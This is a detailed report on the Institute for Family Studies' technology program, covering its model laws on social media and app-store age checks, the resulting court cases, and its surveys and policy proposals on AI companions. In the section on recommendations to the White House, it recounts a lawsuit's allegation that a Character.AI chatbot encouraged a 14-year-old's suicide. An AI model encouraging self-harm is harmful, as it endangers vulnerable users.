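# The Institute for Family Studies' Family First Technology Initiative

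## What the initiative is, who runs it and what it wants

The Family First Technology Initiative is the technology program of the Institute for Family Studies (IFS), a socially conservative think tank in Charlottesville, Virginia. Its staff study how smartphones, social media and artificial intelligence (AI) affect family life, run opinion surveys, and draft bills for state legislators to introduce. Michael Toscano, who ran IFS for six years, directs the program.

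Brad Wilcox, a sociologist at the University of Virginia, founded IFS more than a decade ago, and its research still centers on marriage. He also directs the university's National Marriage Project and leads an IFS program called Get Married, also the title of his 2024 book. The demographer Lyman Stone runs another IFS program, on pronatalism, the view that societies should want and support more births. IFS placed itself on the "center right" in a press release, *IFS Appoints New Executive Director, Carter Skeel* (2025), though "socially conservative" is probably more exact. Toscano has endorsed positions against surrogacy, sex robots and easy access to pornography, and most of the program's close allies work at religious or social-conservative institutions. On corporate power, though, its staff can sound closer to the left than to the Republican Party of a generation ago.

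The technology work started with an event that Wilcox and Toscano held in Richmond, Virginia, in 2019, where several dozen mothers told them that the biggest threat to their families was their children's electronic addiction. This is an insider's account, which Toscano gave to a colleague, Chris Bullivant, in *Putting Family First in Technology*, and mothers who come to an IFS event are not a representative sample of American parents. Still, the story helps explain why IFS first took up phones and social media, as a problem of compulsive use by children, and was already thinking in those terms when AI chatbots arrived.

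Toscano was new to IFS at the time. According to IFS's *Introducing Our New Executive Director*, he had previously worked in research and fundraising. At the National Association of Scholars, a group critical of trends in American universities, he co-wrote *What Does Bowdoin Teach?*, a long report on the liberal arts college. He then worked in fundraising at the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank in New York, and at The King's College, his alma mater, before IFS hired him as executive director.

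The initiative's exact launch date is unclear. IFS was using the name by November 18, 2024, when it published *Stop Digital Harm Launched Today* (2024), a press release for a campaign on app stores. The release listed Toscano as both executive director of IFS and director of the initiative. An interview in which Toscano introduces the initiative comes just before a holiday piece in IFS's running list, *Interview*, so 2024 is a fair guess for the launch. On April 7, 2025, IFS announced that Toscano was stepping down as executive director to run the initiative full time. Carter Skeel, who had managed the business side of the religious-conservative magazine *First Things*, took over IFS.

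### Staff and money

IFS's staff list, *Our People*, included three people working on technology in June 2026, of whom Toscano is the most senior. Outside IFS, he also co-founded the Faith Family Technology Network, according to his IFS biography, *Michael Toscano*.

Jared Hayden is the policy analyst, though IFS's page on him, *Jared Hayden*, also uses the title "policy fellow". He works mainly on children's safety online, including social media, chatbots and AI in schools, and has a side interest in how AI will affect the elderly. He trained in philosophy and theology. Before IFS, he wrote for the Colson Center, a Christian organization, and did research at the Heritage Foundation, the large conservative think tank in Washington, according to a speaker biography from MCC, *Jared Hayden*.

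Daniel Cochrane, the newest of the three, joined in 2026 as a senior fellow for AI and data governance. He also came from Heritage, where he was a senior researcher on technology. Other IFS staff help with particular projects. Research fellow Ken Burchfiel, for instance, worked on a September 2026 survey that asked parents about AI in the classroom, *Parents Support Pausing AI in Schools By 3-to-1* (Hayden, Toscano and Burchfiel, 2026).

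Heritage gave IFS a Heritage Innovation Prize, which Mere Orthodoxy's biography, *Michael Toscano*, credits to Toscano's efforts to advance child-safety laws around the country. Heritage campaigned for some of the same laws and once employed two of the program's three staff, so the prize is better evidence of IFS's standing within their shared movement than of how outsiders see its work.

IFS is a tax-exempt charity that depends on donors. By its own account, charitable giving rose 300 percent in Toscano's six years as executive director, and the staff grew from four to 12. Skeel told Alysse ElHage, in *5 Questions With Family Studies*, that IFS should be an organization of $10 million or more. These figures are for IFS as a whole and don't show what the technology program costs or who pays for it.

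### Aims and methods

IFS says on its page *Family First Technology Initiative* that the program will "produce original reports, develop model policies, and evaluate the effects of new technologies" on American family life, with AI as the named example. The model policies have brought it the most attention. A model bill is a draft law that an outside group offers to legislators, who can introduce it with or without changes. Model bills are useful to state legislators because many work part-time with few staff and may lack the expertise to draft a law regulating Apple or Meta. The outside group, in turn, can offer one good draft in a dozen states. IFS began this work in earnest with a 2022 brief on children and social media, written with the Ethics and Public Policy Center (EPPC), a conservative think tank in Washington. Several states drew on the brief. The 2024 campaign on app stores also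 included a model bill.

A single act of Congress could wipe out years of work in state capitols. Under the doctrine of federal preemption, which comes from the Constitution, a valid federal law overrides state laws that conflict with it, and Congress can also close a whole field to the states. This risk is why Toscano and his allies fought so hard against the 2025 proposal to bar states from regulating AI for ten years. They do not object to federal law as such. Toscano told Bullivant that IFS wants a national law to make pornography sites verify ages, with tougher enforcement than the states can manage.

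In a staff interview, *5 Questions With Family Studies*, Toscano asked Cochrane what "family-first" technology means. Cochrane answered that the well-being of families, including the social and economic conditions they need, should be "the primary goal of innovation". This ambition is much broader than child safety because it also covers workers and the terms on which companies collect data. It would make family welfare a test for the whole industry, while child-safety law only restrains particular products.

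The clearest example so far is *Building a Family-first Digital Economy*, a proposal from August 2026. IFS starts from the claim that people produce nearly all data together. A photograph of a child or a message to a friend carries information about more than one person, so individual rights are a poor fit, and no single household can bargain with a company the size of Google. IFS would have Congress and the states create a right to form "Data Rights Associations", which households, civic institutions and small businesses could join. A technology company would have a legal duty to bargain in good faith with an association over what data it collects, how it uses them and how it shares the proceeds. If talks broke down, a neutral arbitrator would step in. The associations would owe their members duties of care and loyalty, and a regulator would certify them.

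The proposal is roughly a trade union for data, modeled on American labor law, which is odd for a conservative think tank. Unions put pressure on employers by threatening to stop work, but it isn't clear how much it would matter to a company training an AI model on the data of hundreds of millions of people if one association withheld its members' data. Most of the pressure would have to come from the duty to bargain and the arbitrator.

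### "A Future for the Family"

The thinking behind the initiative is in *A Future for the Family*, a manifesto that *First Things* published on January 29, 2025, nine days after Donald Trump returned to the presidency. In it, Toscano, Morell and colleagues (2025) set out what they called a new technology agenda for the right. Clare Morell and Brad Littlejohn work at the EPPC, Jon Askonas teaches politics at the Catholic University of America, and Emma Waters was then at Heritage. Catholic News Agency, in *Catholics back new pro-family agenda on technology and human flourishing*, counted 28 signatories. They include Heritage's president, Kevin Roberts, the Princeton legal philosopher Robert P. George, and one serving politician, Governor Spencer Cox of Utah.

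Toscano and colleagues argue that today's technologies suit families badly because engineers built them "to accomplish military, bureaucratic, and corporate purposes, without regard to effects on families". They blame technology for weakening parents' moral authority, turning children's data and relationships into commodities, and letting companies send abroad the jobs that once supported marriage among the working class. Unlike much of the older American right, they say that the market has failed to correct the problem and that public policy must direct technology toward the family.

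Ten principles follow. Some are unsurprising, such as getting phones and social media out of childhood and screens out of the center of the classroom. Others concern assisted dying, surrogacy, the right to repair one's own equipment, the pace of automation, crewed spaceflight and subsidies for lab-grown meat. AI appears by name once, in a principle on sexuality that lists "AI sexual companions" alongside deepfakes and sex robots. Their common aim is a "re-functionalized household", meaning a home where people once again earn, make and teach things instead of only consuming them.

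As a manifesto, it asserts causes without trying to prove them. Technology surely made it easier to move factory work overseas, but so did trade policy and cheap foreign labor, and the text doesn't separate their effects. IFS's press release for the launch, *A New Pro-Family Tech Agenda for the Right* (2025), cites a 2024 Ipsos survey in which 70 percent of American parents called raising a child in the present age of technology "overwhelming", and 78 percent said children spend too much time on screens and too little learning social skills. The survey is good evidence that parents are worried, but little evidence that technology has weakened the family, which is the claim the ten principles depend on.

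Toscano and Askonas had just argued that technology should be taken seriously as a cause of family decline. They begin their essay *Technology for the American Family* (2025), which IFS carries on its site, by complaining that social conservatives, when asked what undermines the family, "reflexively turn to the culture and the economy".

### Section 230 and the free-market objection

Toscano's favorite piece of history is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, the 1996 law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. In the account he gave Bullivant, the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency paid for the foundations of the internet, and decades later the government opened the network to private business. Congress then protected the young industry with Section 230. Toscano says federal courts read the law so broadly that online companies became immune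 "from practically any liability whatsoever". In his account, this left companies with little reason to make their products safe, and social media filled with bullying, pornography and child sexual abuse material as a result.

Toscano also blames the Supreme Court. In *Reno v. ACLU* (decided in 1997, though Toscano dates it to 1998), the Court struck down rules in the same Communications Decency Act that restricted companies in order to keep indecent material from minors online, but it left the law's protections for companies in place.

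Defenders of Section 230 would respond that a site hosting millions of posts can't check each one, and that without the law's protection it might face a lawsuit over any of them. In their view, it would then delete many posts or stop hosting ordinary people's speech at all. Toscano doesn't address that argument in the interview.

When Congress considered blocking state AI laws in 2025, Toscano thought it was "about to repeat the Section 230 fiasco" by protecting a powerful new industry before anyone knew what harm it might do. The comparison is loose, since Section 230 stops people from suing over other people's posts, while the 2025 proposal would have stopped states from regulating AI. Section 230 also doesn't fit AI very well, because a chatbot writes its own replies. But the comparison has some force as a point about timing. Congress granted the Section 230 protection in 1996, before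 modern social media existed, and has found it very hard to take back.

Free-market conservatives object to the whole approach. They say that if parents want safer phones, companies have every reason to sell them. They argue that rules slow down useful inventions and often help the largest companies, which can afford the lawyers. They also warn that if government gains the power to steer technology toward the good of the family, people with different ideas of that good will one day hold that power.

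Toscano answers in part that there was never a free market here to protect, because Washington paid for the research and then excused the companies from ordinary liability law. Toscano cites the economist Mariana Mazzucato for the claim that every technology underlying the smartphone came out of defense and intelligence contracts. Mazzucato's own argument is weaker, since it concerns public funding in general, including civilian research. But it is enough to support the conclusion that if the state built the industry and shields it, asking the state to attach conditions is hardly an invasion of private enterprise.

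A WORLD Opinions column, *The family and technology* (2025), describes conservatism's relationship to technology as "ambiguous" and cites decades of conservative campaigns against television shows, video gambling and online pornography. Toscano and colleagues say they favor innovation and economic dynamism, and in several of their principles they ask for less government, such as fewer restrictions on producing things at home. In the press release, Toscano appealed to the "tech right", the Silicon Valley wing of Trump's coalition, to work with the pro-family movement.

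The underlying disagreement is about where to start. On the Future of Life Institute's podcast, in *Why AI Chatbots Are a Rival to the Family (with Michael Toscano)* (2026), Toscano explained Catholic social teaching, a tradition in which the family comes before both the market and the state and each has duties toward it. Someone who starts from that tradition will not see the market's results as a neutral baseline, while a free-market conservative more or less will. The history of Section 230 won't settle that disagreement. It is a good argument for ending a special privilege, but a much weaker one for age checks, parental consent rules or a policy on lab-grown meat. A conservative who fully accepted it could still want Congress only to repeal the liability shield and let parents sue.

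## Model laws on social media and app stores, 2022 to 2026

In 2022, IFS and the EPPC published *Protecting Teens from Big Tech*, a brief that offered state legislators five ways to restrain social media companies. It had four authors: Clare Morell of the EPPC; Wilcox; Adam Candeub, a law professor who had worked on telecommunications policy in the first Trump administration; and Jean Twenge, a psychologist who wrote *iGen*, a book on teenagers who grew up with smartphones. *Protecting Teens from Big Tech* thanks Toscano for "guidance and direction" and states that he "facilitated this brief's production", so he seems to have organized the work rather than written it (Morell, Candeub and colleagues, 2022).

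Under the proposals, pornography sites and social media platforms would have to verify users' ages by something better than a typed birth date. Companies would need a parent's consent to make any online contract with someone under 18. Parents would get full access to the accounts of 13- to 17-year-olds, including private messages. Platforms would block access to those accounts overnight, for example from 10:30 p.m. to 6:30 a.m. Parents could also sue a company that broke any of these rules and collect damages fixed in advance, since it is hard to prove how much harm a single violation did. The version on the Institute for Family Studies website ends with a "bonus proposal" to ban social media for everyone under 18.

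Morell and colleagues knew that courts would strike down at least one of these ideas as the law then stood. In *Ashcroft v. ACLU* (2004), the Supreme Court had ruled against a federal law requiring age checks on pornography, because filters seemed likely to work better and burden adults less. They argued that filters had plainly failed and that a state law could prompt the Court to reconsider, so the brief was partly a plan for test cases.

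### Utah and the states that followed

On March 23, 2023, Governor Spencer Cox of Utah, who later signed the *First Things* manifesto, signed two bills. SB 152 required social media companies to verify users' ages, get a parent's consent for any minor's account and give that parent full access to it. It also barred targeted advertising to minors and messages to minors from adults they hadn't befriended. HB 311 gave parents a private right of action, which let them sue companies themselves over harm from addictive design, and required the company to prove that its product was not to blame. Utah passed a third law, on pornography sites, in the same session. It had then enacted some version of all five ideas within a year of the brief.

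Introducing an interview with Morell, the Institute for Family Studies wrote that the brief inspired Utah's law "in part". One small piece of textual evidence for this is that Utah's overnight shutdown ran from 10:30 p.m. to 6:30 a.m., the same hours that Morell and colleagues had suggested as an example.

Arkansas, Louisiana and Texas passed their own laws later in 2023. In *Protecting Kids Online*, Candeub, Morell and Toscano trace all four states' laws to the brief, though they are not neutral judges of their own influence. They also concede that the laws differ a lot. Some give parents full access, others give them only a few controls, and some have large exemptions.

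NetChoice, a trade group for large technology companies, sued over Arkansas's law, and in 2023 a federal judge issued an injunction that stopped the state from enforcing it. According to Judge Timothy Brooks's opinion in *NetChoice, LLC v. Griffin* (2023), the group argued that nobody could tell which companies the law covered. It also argued that age checks burdened adults' and minors' access to lawful speech without being closely fitted to the harm the law targeted.

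### The 2023 model bill

The injunction led three of the program's allies and staff, Candeub, Morell and Toscano, to draft a law for other states to copy that would better withstand legal challenges. *Model Legislation for Age Verification of Social Media* (October 2023) builds on Utah's first statute and covers any website or app that is open to the public, lets people create accounts and exists mainly so that users can post and send messages to one another. It includes collaborative online games but excludes email and sites that mostly offer news, sports or entertainment chosen by the provider.

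A covered company would have to check the age of every account holder in the state, including adults. If existing account holders don't verify their age within 14 days of their next attempt to log in, the company must lock them out. Users can't verify their age simply by stating it. The company should offer as many verification methods as feasible, such as a driver's license or a financial document, and it may use an outside firm or rely on a device's settings. Once the user has access, whoever checked their age must delete the identifying information.

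For a minor, the company must also verify the parent's age. The parent then either swears under penalty of perjury that they are the child's parent or guardian, or supplies evidence such as a birth certificate or school records. Parents can withdraw consent in writing at any time. They also get a password that lets them read the child's posts and messages, change privacy settings and limit time on the service. A state that finds this too intrusive can choose a clause that gives parents control over settings and time but no access to messages.

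There are two options for public enforcement. A consumer protection agency can fine a company up to $2,500 per violation after giving it 30 days to fix the problem, or prosecutors and the state attorney general can bring cases. Private lawsuits are a much greater financial threat. A successful plaintiff would get actual damages or $10,000 per incident, whichever is greater, plus punitive damages and legal fees. A platform that wrongly let 1,000 children open accounts could owe $10 million before any punitive damages.

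In a footnote, Candeub and colleagues suggest dropping public enforcement, as Texas did in its anti-abortion law. Companies usually challenge a law early by suing the official who would enforce it, and if only private citizens can enforce it, there may be no official to sue. The tactic protects a law whether or not it is constitutional. The bill also borrows from Texas in its severability clause, which asks courts to save whatever parts of the law they can. The clause refers to the Texas Constitution, although the bill is meant for use in any state.

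The main fix after Arkansas was a new definition of a social media platform. Candeub and colleagues took theirs from a Texas law on how platforms moderate posts, which the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit had upheld. They thought courts would consider it content-neutral, meaning that it does not single out speech by subject. They also added the privacy provisions, and recommended full parental access partly because Brooks had stressed the importance of parents' involvement. In 2024 the Supreme Court set aside the Fifth Circuit's decision, which weakened the legal support for the definition. A challenger could also argue that the exemption for news and sports sites singles out speech by subject.

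### Terms of service as a contract

The model laws rest on the theory that opening an account forms a contract, because the user agrees to terms of service. States make most contract law. They already require a parent's consent for tattoos and liability waivers, so under this theory they should be able to require it for opening accounts. A minor can usually back out of a contract, but some courts hold minors to the value of what they received, and Morell and colleagues argue that parents could end up paying. Morell told the Institute for Family Studies that a rule about opening accounts should also escape the federal children's privacy law of 1998, which overrides some state rules on collecting children's data.

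It is a clever theory, but I doubt that contracts are what worries anyone here.

If Instagram dropped its terms of service, the contract problem would disappear, but Candeub and colleagues would still want parents to decide. They argue that social media is "inherently harmful" to children whatever its content, which is a claim about the product. They also quote Justice Clarence Thomas for the view that freedom of speech, as originally understood, includes no right to speak to minors without going through their parents. Thomas wrote that in a 2011 dissent that no other justice joined, when the Court struck down California's limits on selling violent video games to minors.

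### App stores and one child's download

Brooks had noted in the Arkansas case that iPhones and iPads already let parents choose apps and limit screen time. In *The Case for App Stores to Age Gate Harmful Online Products*, Joel Thayer (2025), a lawyer and president of the Digital Progress Institute, credits the judge with showing states that they could act through the app stores. The remark reads more naturally as a reason why Arkansas didn't need its law. Still, checking ages in the app stores had practical appeal, because nearly every phone app passes through Apple or Google and those two companies could check each user once.

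Morell and Toscano had made a similar case in November 2023 in *Making Smartphones and App Stores Safe for Kids*. They argued that corner shops must check a customer's age before selling cigarettes while app stores have no such duty, and that commissions of up to 30 percent discourage Apple and Google from turning young customers away. They treated accurate age ratings as something for companies to adopt voluntarily or under a legal settlement, because the First Amendment limits what lawmakers can require. A year later, IFS put ratings into a model bill as part of its "Stop Digital Harm" campaign. The bill requires a store or developer that displays ratings to display them accurately, but it doesn't clearly require anyone to display them.

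Under the Institute for Family Studies' model bill, the *App Store Accountability Act*, an app store must verify a child's age and assign an age category before the child can download an app. A 14-year-old, for example, is a "teenager", a category that runs from 13 to 16. When the child tries to download an app, the store must ask a parent, whom it has verified as an adult. The parent sees the app's minimum age, rating and content descriptions, and approves or declines. The store must ask again for each additional app and each purchase inside an app.

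If the parent approves, the store sends the developer a signal with the child's age category and confirmation of the parent's consent. The bill doesn't require the store to share anything else. The developer must use the signal, and must let parents see how long the child spends on the app and set a daily limit. If the app's rating or the nature of its service changes, the developer must notify the parents and get their consent again. A developer that relied on the store's signal has a defense if the signal was wrong.

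The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, and parents can sue, but only for their actual losses. These remedies are much milder than those in the 2023 bill. The proof of parenthood is also milder, since the store must establish that the person approving is an adult but is not explicitly required to establish that the adult is the child's parent. A child can avoid the download steps by opening a video service in a web browser instead of its app. The definition of an app is broad enough to include AI companions, for which IFS later sought separate age limits.

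### Enactment and the dispute over credit

Utah again acted first, passing SB 142 in 2025. State senator Todd Weiler sponsored it, and Representative James Dunnigan carried it in the House. IFS's two-page fact sheet lists both men as supporters and Toscano as the contact. Weiler also urged passage in a newspaper column, *App Stores Are Exploiting Our Children. We Must Change That*, written with Toscano, child-safety advocate Melissa McKay and Dawn Hawkins, who heads the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an anti-pornography group. Texas and Louisiana passed similar laws the same year.

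Several groups claim to have helped draft the act. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation's *Internet Safety Month Victories* credits McKay and Thayer with writing it, with the center's help. Thayer says his institute helped design its legal and policy framework. The Daily Citizen's *Proposed 'App Store Accountability' Act Would Force Apps and App Stores* traces the federal version to a model by the Digital Childhood Alliance, a coalition that McKay chairs. The Texas Public Policy Foundation published *App Store Accountability Act* (2025) as part of its own campaign for the Texas bill.

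These accounts are mostly compatible. McKay, Thayer and Hawkins appear among the backers in the Institute for Family Studies' *App Store Accountability Act Legislative Toolkit*, and Morell and Toscano had thanked McKay in 2023 for inspiring many of their ideas. IFS seems to have been an early organizer and publisher of a shared project rather than its sole author. Later states also did not simply copy the toolkit. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 Age Assurance Report* (2026) traces the term "significant change", used for a change that triggers a new notice to parents, to Utah's act and finds that later state bills adopted it. The toolkit's bill doesn't use the term.

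### The laws in court

The plan to overturn the old rule on pornography worked. Texas passed an age verification law for pornography sites in 2023, the adult industry's trade group sued, and Wilcox filed a friend-of-the-court brief in the case. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld the law 6 to 3. Thomas wrote for the majority that states may keep minors from material that is obscene for them, and that an age check burdens adults only incidentally. The dissenters would have applied the stricter test the Court used in *Ashcroft*. The decision doesn't settle whether the social media laws are constitutional, because most of what teenagers see on Instagram is speech they have a right to see.

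Those laws have fared much worse. In 2024, Utah replaced its 2023 statutes with two new ones that it hoped would survive a legal challenge, but both are on hold until the Tenth Circuit rules, according to the Utah House of Representatives' *2026* (2026). The House also credits its laws with helping to produce a $12.2 billion settlement with Meta, which includes stronger age verification and more parental controls. If the laws did help, Utah got part of what it wanted from one company even though it could not enforce the new statutes.

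In Arkansas, the district court permanently blocked the original law on March 31, 2025, and the state appealed to the Eighth Circuit, according to NetChoice. Law360's *NetChoice v. Griffin et al* lists further injunctions against follow-up laws in December 2025 and April 2026. The Arkansas Attorney General (2026) is appealing the injunction against one of these laws, Act 900, which requires the safest settings on children's accounts and a nightly pause in notifications. A federal judge ruled against Louisiana's social media law in December 2025. In Texas, a Fifth Circuit panel partly upheld a block on a law requiring companies to filter what minors see, but the full court has agreed to rehear the case, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Will Review Texas Content-Filtering Law Ruling*.

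Appeals courts elsewhere have recently been more favorable to such laws. In June 2026 the Sixth Circuit revived an Ohio law that requires a parent's consent before a child under 16 can agree to a platform's terms of service, an approach very close to the contract theory. The ruling was at best a partial endorsement. Bloomberg Law's *Sixth Circuit Revives Ohio's Social Media Limits for Minors* (2026) reports that the panel split and held that NetChoice was the wrong party to assert children's rights. In October another appeals court lifted the block on a similar Georgia law, according to MediaPost's *Court Lifts Block On Georgia Parental Consent Law* (2026). NetChoice is preparing to take the Ohio case to the Supreme Court.

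The app store laws have fared better in court. Judge Robert Pitman blocked the Texas law in December 2025, before it took effect, but the Fifth Circuit let the state enforce it from late May 2026 while the appeal continues. Law360's *5th Circ. Unblocks Texas App Age-Check Law During Appeal* describes the Fifth Circuit's order as a pause on Pitman's ruling, based on the judges' view that Texas will probably win. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation wrongly celebrated the order as a dismissal of the challenges. On July 6 the Supreme Court declined to intervene, without giving reasons, according to *Supreme Court lets Texas app age verification law stay in effect* (Cobler and Nguyen, 2026).

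According to the Utah House of Representatives, challengers withdrew their suit against Utah's app store law after the attorney general's office clarified that only private parties can enforce it. Candeub and colleagues had described this advantage of private enforcement in their 2023 footnote. Louisiana's app store law had not yet taken effect when Cobler and Nguyen reported on the Texas case.

### Privacy and free speech

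Companies have to check every user's age to identify minors. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, warns in *The App Store Accountability Act would undermine privacy and parental choice* that app stores would have to collect government IDs or face scans from potentially hundreds of millions of people. Civil liberties groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, backed NetChoice in the Arkansas appeal.

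Candeub and colleagues respond that technology has made the objection outdated. A cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof lets people prove that they are over 18 without revealing who they are, in what they say is under a minute. But their bill permits such methods without requiring them, so a company could comply by asking for a driver's license. The method also does little for a parent who has to send in a child's birth certificate.

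Thayer's reply defending the app store approach is better. Users would prove their age once, to a company that already holds their payment details, and each app would receive little more than a yes or no. He goes too far in suggesting that the stores already have all the age information they need. According to IFS's own fact sheet, Apple and Google ask for birth dates, which the law would require them to verify.

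Pitman compared the Texas law's burden on free speech to making every bookstore check ages at the door and get a parent's permission before a teenager could enter or buy a book. Thayer thinks the law is constitutional because it covers every app, which means the state isn't singling out disfavored speech, and a parent can approve any app. Pitman objects to that breadth because it puts a barrier in front of news, books and games that nobody thinks are harmful. Narrowing the law to dangerous apps would address his objection, but opponents could then argue that it targets content.

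### Does social media make teenagers ill?

The argument for all these laws is that social media harms adolescents. Morell and colleagues point out that depression, self-harm and suicide rose sharply among American adolescents between 2011 and 2019, as social media became nearly unavoidable. Teenagers who spend five or more hours a day on it are twice as likely to be depressed as those who don't use it, and heavy users sleep about an hour less a night. They add that several randomized experiments show a causal effect.

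The national trend and the figures on heavy users are correlations. Unhappy teenagers may turn to their phones more, and other things also changed after 2011. Experiments are stronger evidence because researchers choose at random who cuts back, but a trial in which individuals give up an app for a few weeks can't easily explain a decade-long trend or predict the effect of a state law. *netchoice*, a collection of posts by Masnick and Gellis on the technology blog Techdirt, accuses the Sixth Circuit of repeating horror stories and ignoring substantial evidence that the issue is more complicated.

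In Arkansas, by contrast, NetChoice argued only that the state had chosen an unconstitutional remedy. It did not dispute that social media poses risks to minors' mental and physical health. A court can therefore accept much of the evidence of harm and still strike down the law.

The 2022 brief supports the complete ban with the argument that social media changes the whole social life of a school, even for children who stay off it. This argument fits a parental consent requirement less well, because a child whose parent refuses consent still has friends who are all online. That would begin to change if the law led enough parents in one school to refuse.

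## The case against AI companions, 2024 to 2026

Under the app store bills, parents can approve or refuse an AI companion like any other app. IFS now wants stricter rules for these products, which companies design or sell as friends, romantic partners or confidants. Its case is partly about children's safety and partly about marriage, a concern that extends to adults. IFS argues that fewer people may look for a husband or wife if they can get affection from software. Its first survey on the subject was of adults.

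### Surveys on AI friends and lovers

In May and June 2024, the polling company YouGov surveyed 2,000 Americans aged 18 to 39 for the initiative, half from Generation Z and half millennials, and weighted the answers to match the population. *Artificial Intelligence and Relationships* (Wang and Toscano, 2024), co-written by IFS's director of research, Wendy Wang, reported that a quarter of these young adults believed AI could replace real-life romance.

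Respondents rated how likely it was that AI girlfriends or boyfriends "have the potential to replace real-life romantic relationships", on a four-point scale from "not at all likely" to "very likely" with no "don't know" option. The 25 percent presumably combines "somewhat likely" and "very likely". It isn't clear what "replace" means, so someone who thought a few lonely people would settle for a chatbot could have given the same answer as someone who expected dating to end.

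Far fewer people wanted a companion for themselves. Of the whole sample, 11 percent were open to an AI friend or already had one, 57 percent were opposed or uncomfortable, and 32 percent had mixed feelings or weren't sure. Only people who were neither married nor living with a partner answered the question about an AI romantic partner. Of these, 7 percent were open to one or had one, 71 percent were opposed or uncomfortable, and 22 percent were undecided.

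Only 1 percent of respondents, about 20 people, said they already had an AI friend. Wang and Toscano write that this 1 percent "marks the beginning of a profound change" toward a world where people have romances with machines. Twenty people are weak evidence for that claim, and they reported having an AI friend, not a romantic partner.

Among single respondents, at least 80 percent of those earning $100,000 or more rejected AI romance, against 64 percent of those earning under $40,000. Of people who spent more than six hours of their free time online each day, 16 percent were open to an AI friend, against 9 percent of others. Daily viewers of pornography were the most open, at 21 percent, against 8 percent of people who rarely or never watch it. They were also more likely to think AI could replace romance (35 percent against 20). But IFS estimates that only about one in ten people under 40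 watch pornography daily, so this group probably had around 200 people. The 3 percent of them who had an AI friend would be about six people.

Fifty-five percent of respondents found AI in general threatening or concerning, and 45 percent found it intriguing or exciting. Poorer respondents were more worried about AI but less opposed to AI romance. Grant Bailey, an IFS research fellow, and Toscano tried to explain this in *AI Lovers Are Coming, But We Don’t Have to Accept Them*. They argue that marriage has collapsed in many working-class communities and that AI companies will exploit this. They add that lower-income Americans believe more strongly that AI relationships are coming, although Wang and Toscano had found no significant difference by income in whether people thought AI could replace romance.

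In February 2025, Burchfiel, Hayden and Toscano reanalyzed the same data in *Young Adults From Intact Families Are Less Comfortable With AI Relationships*, for the Institute for Family Studies. They called a family intact if the respondent's parents were married when the respondent was 16. Sixty-one percent of respondents from intact families opposed AI friendships, compared with 52 percent of the rest. Among single respondents, 75 percent of those from intact families opposed AI romance, compared with 66 percent of the rest.

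Burchfiel and colleagues had expected people from intact families to be the least open to AI relationships, and they report that this was wrong. Openness was very low in both groups and had no meaningful link to family background. The people who weren't against AI relationships were mostly unsure about them. Burchfiel and colleagues suggest that growing up with two married parents accustoms children to the "concrete presence" of other people. Income could also explain the gap in opposition, since richer respondents were more opposed to AI romance and married parents tend to have more money. The paper compares simple percentages, which can't separate the two explanations.

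### Five recommendations to the White House

In early 2025 the Trump administration asked the public for ideas for its AI Action Plan. Toscano and Hayden (2025) offered five ideas in *Protecting the Family in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. They praised Trump for listing human flourishing first among the goals of his executive order on AI and argued that no policy can promote flourishing without strengthening families.

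The first recommendation was a President's Council on Technology and the Family to advise the executive branch. The second was a family impact assessment, with wording based on a 1999 federal law. Agencies would review whether a federally funded AI research project strengthens or erodes marriage and parents' authority, raises or lowers family income, and helps the family perform its functions or "outsources" them. They would send the results each year to the council and the committees that oversee AI research. Nothing in the proposal would stop a project that did badly. The review would also miss most AI companions, because private companies build them without federal research grants.

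The third recommendation is that the government add benchmarks for family well-being to its AI research strategy and appoint experts on families to its AI committees.

The fourth recommendation was help for workers who lose their jobs to AI, with trucking as the main example. Trucking employs millions of working-class men, and research by Grant Martsolf and Wilcox links it to higher marriage rates than jobs in retail, health care or food service. Toscano and Hayden quote an earlier essay by Askonas and Toscano, which warned that firing large numbers of truckers within a few years "would destroy millions of families". Unemployment does strain marriages, but for that warning to be accurate, it would have to ruin most truckers' households. Under the recommendation, Congress would revive Trade Adjustment Assistance, which helped workers displaced by foreign trade until it expired in 2022, and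 add a version for workers displaced by technology. The Labor and Commerce departments would look into grants for retraining and for the hardest-hit regions.

Their last recommendation was to protect minors from AI-generated sexual abuse images, from cheating with AI at school and from chatbots sold as friends or partners. They cited the case of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who, they wrote, took his own life with the encouragement of a Character.AI chatbot. Character.AI lets users talk to invented personalities. The claim comes from a lawsuit by Setzer's mother, and their source for it is a *New York Times* article headlined "Can A.I. Be Blamed for a Teen's Suicide?" A year later, the Institute for Family Studies' *The Emerging AI Policy Consensus* (2026) used the more careful phrase "allegedly encouraged by AI chatbots".

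Toscano and Hayden also misreport IFS's research. They told the White House that young adults from non-intact families were much more likely to be open to AI friends and partners, citing the February 2025 analysis, which had found no such link. They describe the 25 percent figure as a "despairing view," but YouGov didn't ask whether people were glad or sorry that AI might replace romance.

Under the same heading, they called AI sexual and romantic companions "predatory" and said that companies should not be allowed to sell them in the United States at all, even to adults. They argued for including adults on the grounds that despair about romance will reduce marriages and births. That argument depends heavily on that reading of the 25 percent.

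### Data and bargaining power

*Toward Associational Data Rights* (Cochrane, Prewitt and colleagues, 2026), the program's longest policy paper on AI so far, sets out IFS's proposal for data associations that would bargain with technology companies. The paper followed a working group that Cochrane convened. His co-authors come from outside the religious right: Matt Prewitt co-founded the RadicalxChange Foundation, Lacey Strahm works at OpenMined and Salomé Viljoen teaches law at the University of Michigan.

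Cochrane and colleagues count as jointly produced both what relatives and friends reveal about one another and what a person and a company make together, as when someone types a question into a chatbot and receives an answer. The company that collects the data still decides alone what to do with it, which they call "infocapture". In their view, individual rights and top-down privacy rules both often fail to correct this.

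This matters for companions because chat logs are especially valuable for training AI models. An association could, in principle, refuse to let a company use its members' intimate conversations to build a more engaging chatbot. It would do less for a lonely teenager who has never heard of it and likes the chatbot as it is. Cochrane and colleagues accept that children and families need minimum legal protections as well.

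In their summary they also write, as though it were settled, that AI companions "are displacing human relationships" and worsening a crisis in marriage.

### Chatbots as rivals to the family

Toscano objects most deeply to AI taking on human roles. In Point of View's *AI Threat to Children*, a repost of a *National Review* article, he says products offered as a better therapist, priest or friend are "an attack on what it means to be human beings". He thinks AI should not interfere with people's social nature.

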